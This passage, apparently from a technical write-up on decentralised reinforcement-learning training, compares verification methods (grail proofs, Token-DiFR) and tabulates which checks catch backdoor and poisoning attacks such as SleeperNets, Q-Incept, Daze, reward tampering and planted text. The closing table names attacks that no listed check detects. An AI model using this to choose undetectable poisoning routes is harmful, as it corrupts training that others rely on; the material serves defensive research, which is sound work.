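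The proof takes 4 bytes per token, half the size of TOPLOC's. Miahi and Belilovsky put its security at about 148 bits, meaning that guessing a valid proof would take around $2^{148}$ attempts. Four bytes are only 32 bits, so this figure must combine several tokens. Their short description gives no detection rates.

They also say the grail proof ensures that contributors can't use outdated weights. This is hard to guarantee because, according to the same paper, about 99% of a model's weights look identical from one update to the next at the precision used for generation. The activations might still differ enough to reveal an old version, but that would need testing. Like TOPLOC, the grail proof can't establish that the model chose the words.

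### Checking that the model chose the words

Karvonen and colleagues propose a method that comes closer to this. A language model gives every possible token a score, and the software adds a random number to each score and chooses the token with the highest total. If the contributor and the validator use the same random seed, they add the same numbers and should nearly always choose the same token. In tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly.

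Where they differ, the method, Token-DiFR, measures by how much:

$$\text{difference} = \left(\ell_{\hat{t}} + \tau g_{\hat{t}}\right) - \left(\ell_{t^*} + \tau g_{t^*}\right)$$

Here $\ell$ is the model's score for a token, $g$ is the random number, and $\tau$ is the temperature, which sets how much the random number counts. $\hat{t}$ is the token the validator would choose, and $t^*$ is the one the contributor submitted. If their totals are 5.2 and 5.1, the difference of 0.1 could easily be rounding error. If the contributor inserted a token with a total of −8, the difference is 13.2.

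The contributor's computer does no extra work, but a validator needs many tokens to detect small problems. Token-DiFR reliably detected a model compressed to 4-bit numbers within 300 tokens. In another test, the software picked randomly between the two most likely tokens 1% of the time. For one of the models, averaging the differences failed to detect this when the test allowed for different types of hardware, but giving more weight to rare, large differences detected it.

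That adjustment would probably help against a planted phrase too, since averaging could otherwise hide a few very large differences. But Karvonen and colleagues tested faults and cheaper models, not text planted to influence training. The method also doesn't check rewards.

### Which checks catch which attacks

In the table below, "code checks" covers hashes, signatures, provenance and tests with known transitions. Entries marked (M) are based on published measurements: the rewards Rathbun and colleagues recorded in Q\*bert, and Ong and colleagues' tests of different models and prompts. The other entries are inferences from how each attack and check works.

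| Attack | Code checks | Two logs | Reward range | Importance ratio | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer code adds triggers after the agent acts and stores very large rewards, as in SleeperNets | Often | Yes | Yes (M) | Often | Not applicable |
| Buffer code relabels actions and keeps rewards within limits, as in Q-Incept | Often | Yes | No (M) | Yes, unless the code also corrects the probability | Not applicable |
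| Buffer code alters observations before the agent acts | Often | Only if the first log comes before the change | Only if rewards leave the range | No | Not applicable |
| Someone edits only the rewards in stored records | No | Yes | Only if rewards leave the range | No | No |
| A malicious simulator returns altered observations, as in Daze | Only if they cover the simulator | No | No | No | Not applicable |
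| A contributor uses a different model or a changed prompt | No | No | No | No, if the trainer recomputes probabilities | Yes (M) |
| A contributor plants text in a correct answer | No | No | No | No, if the trainer recomputes probabilities | No |
| A contributor reports a false reward within the limits | No | No | No | No | No |
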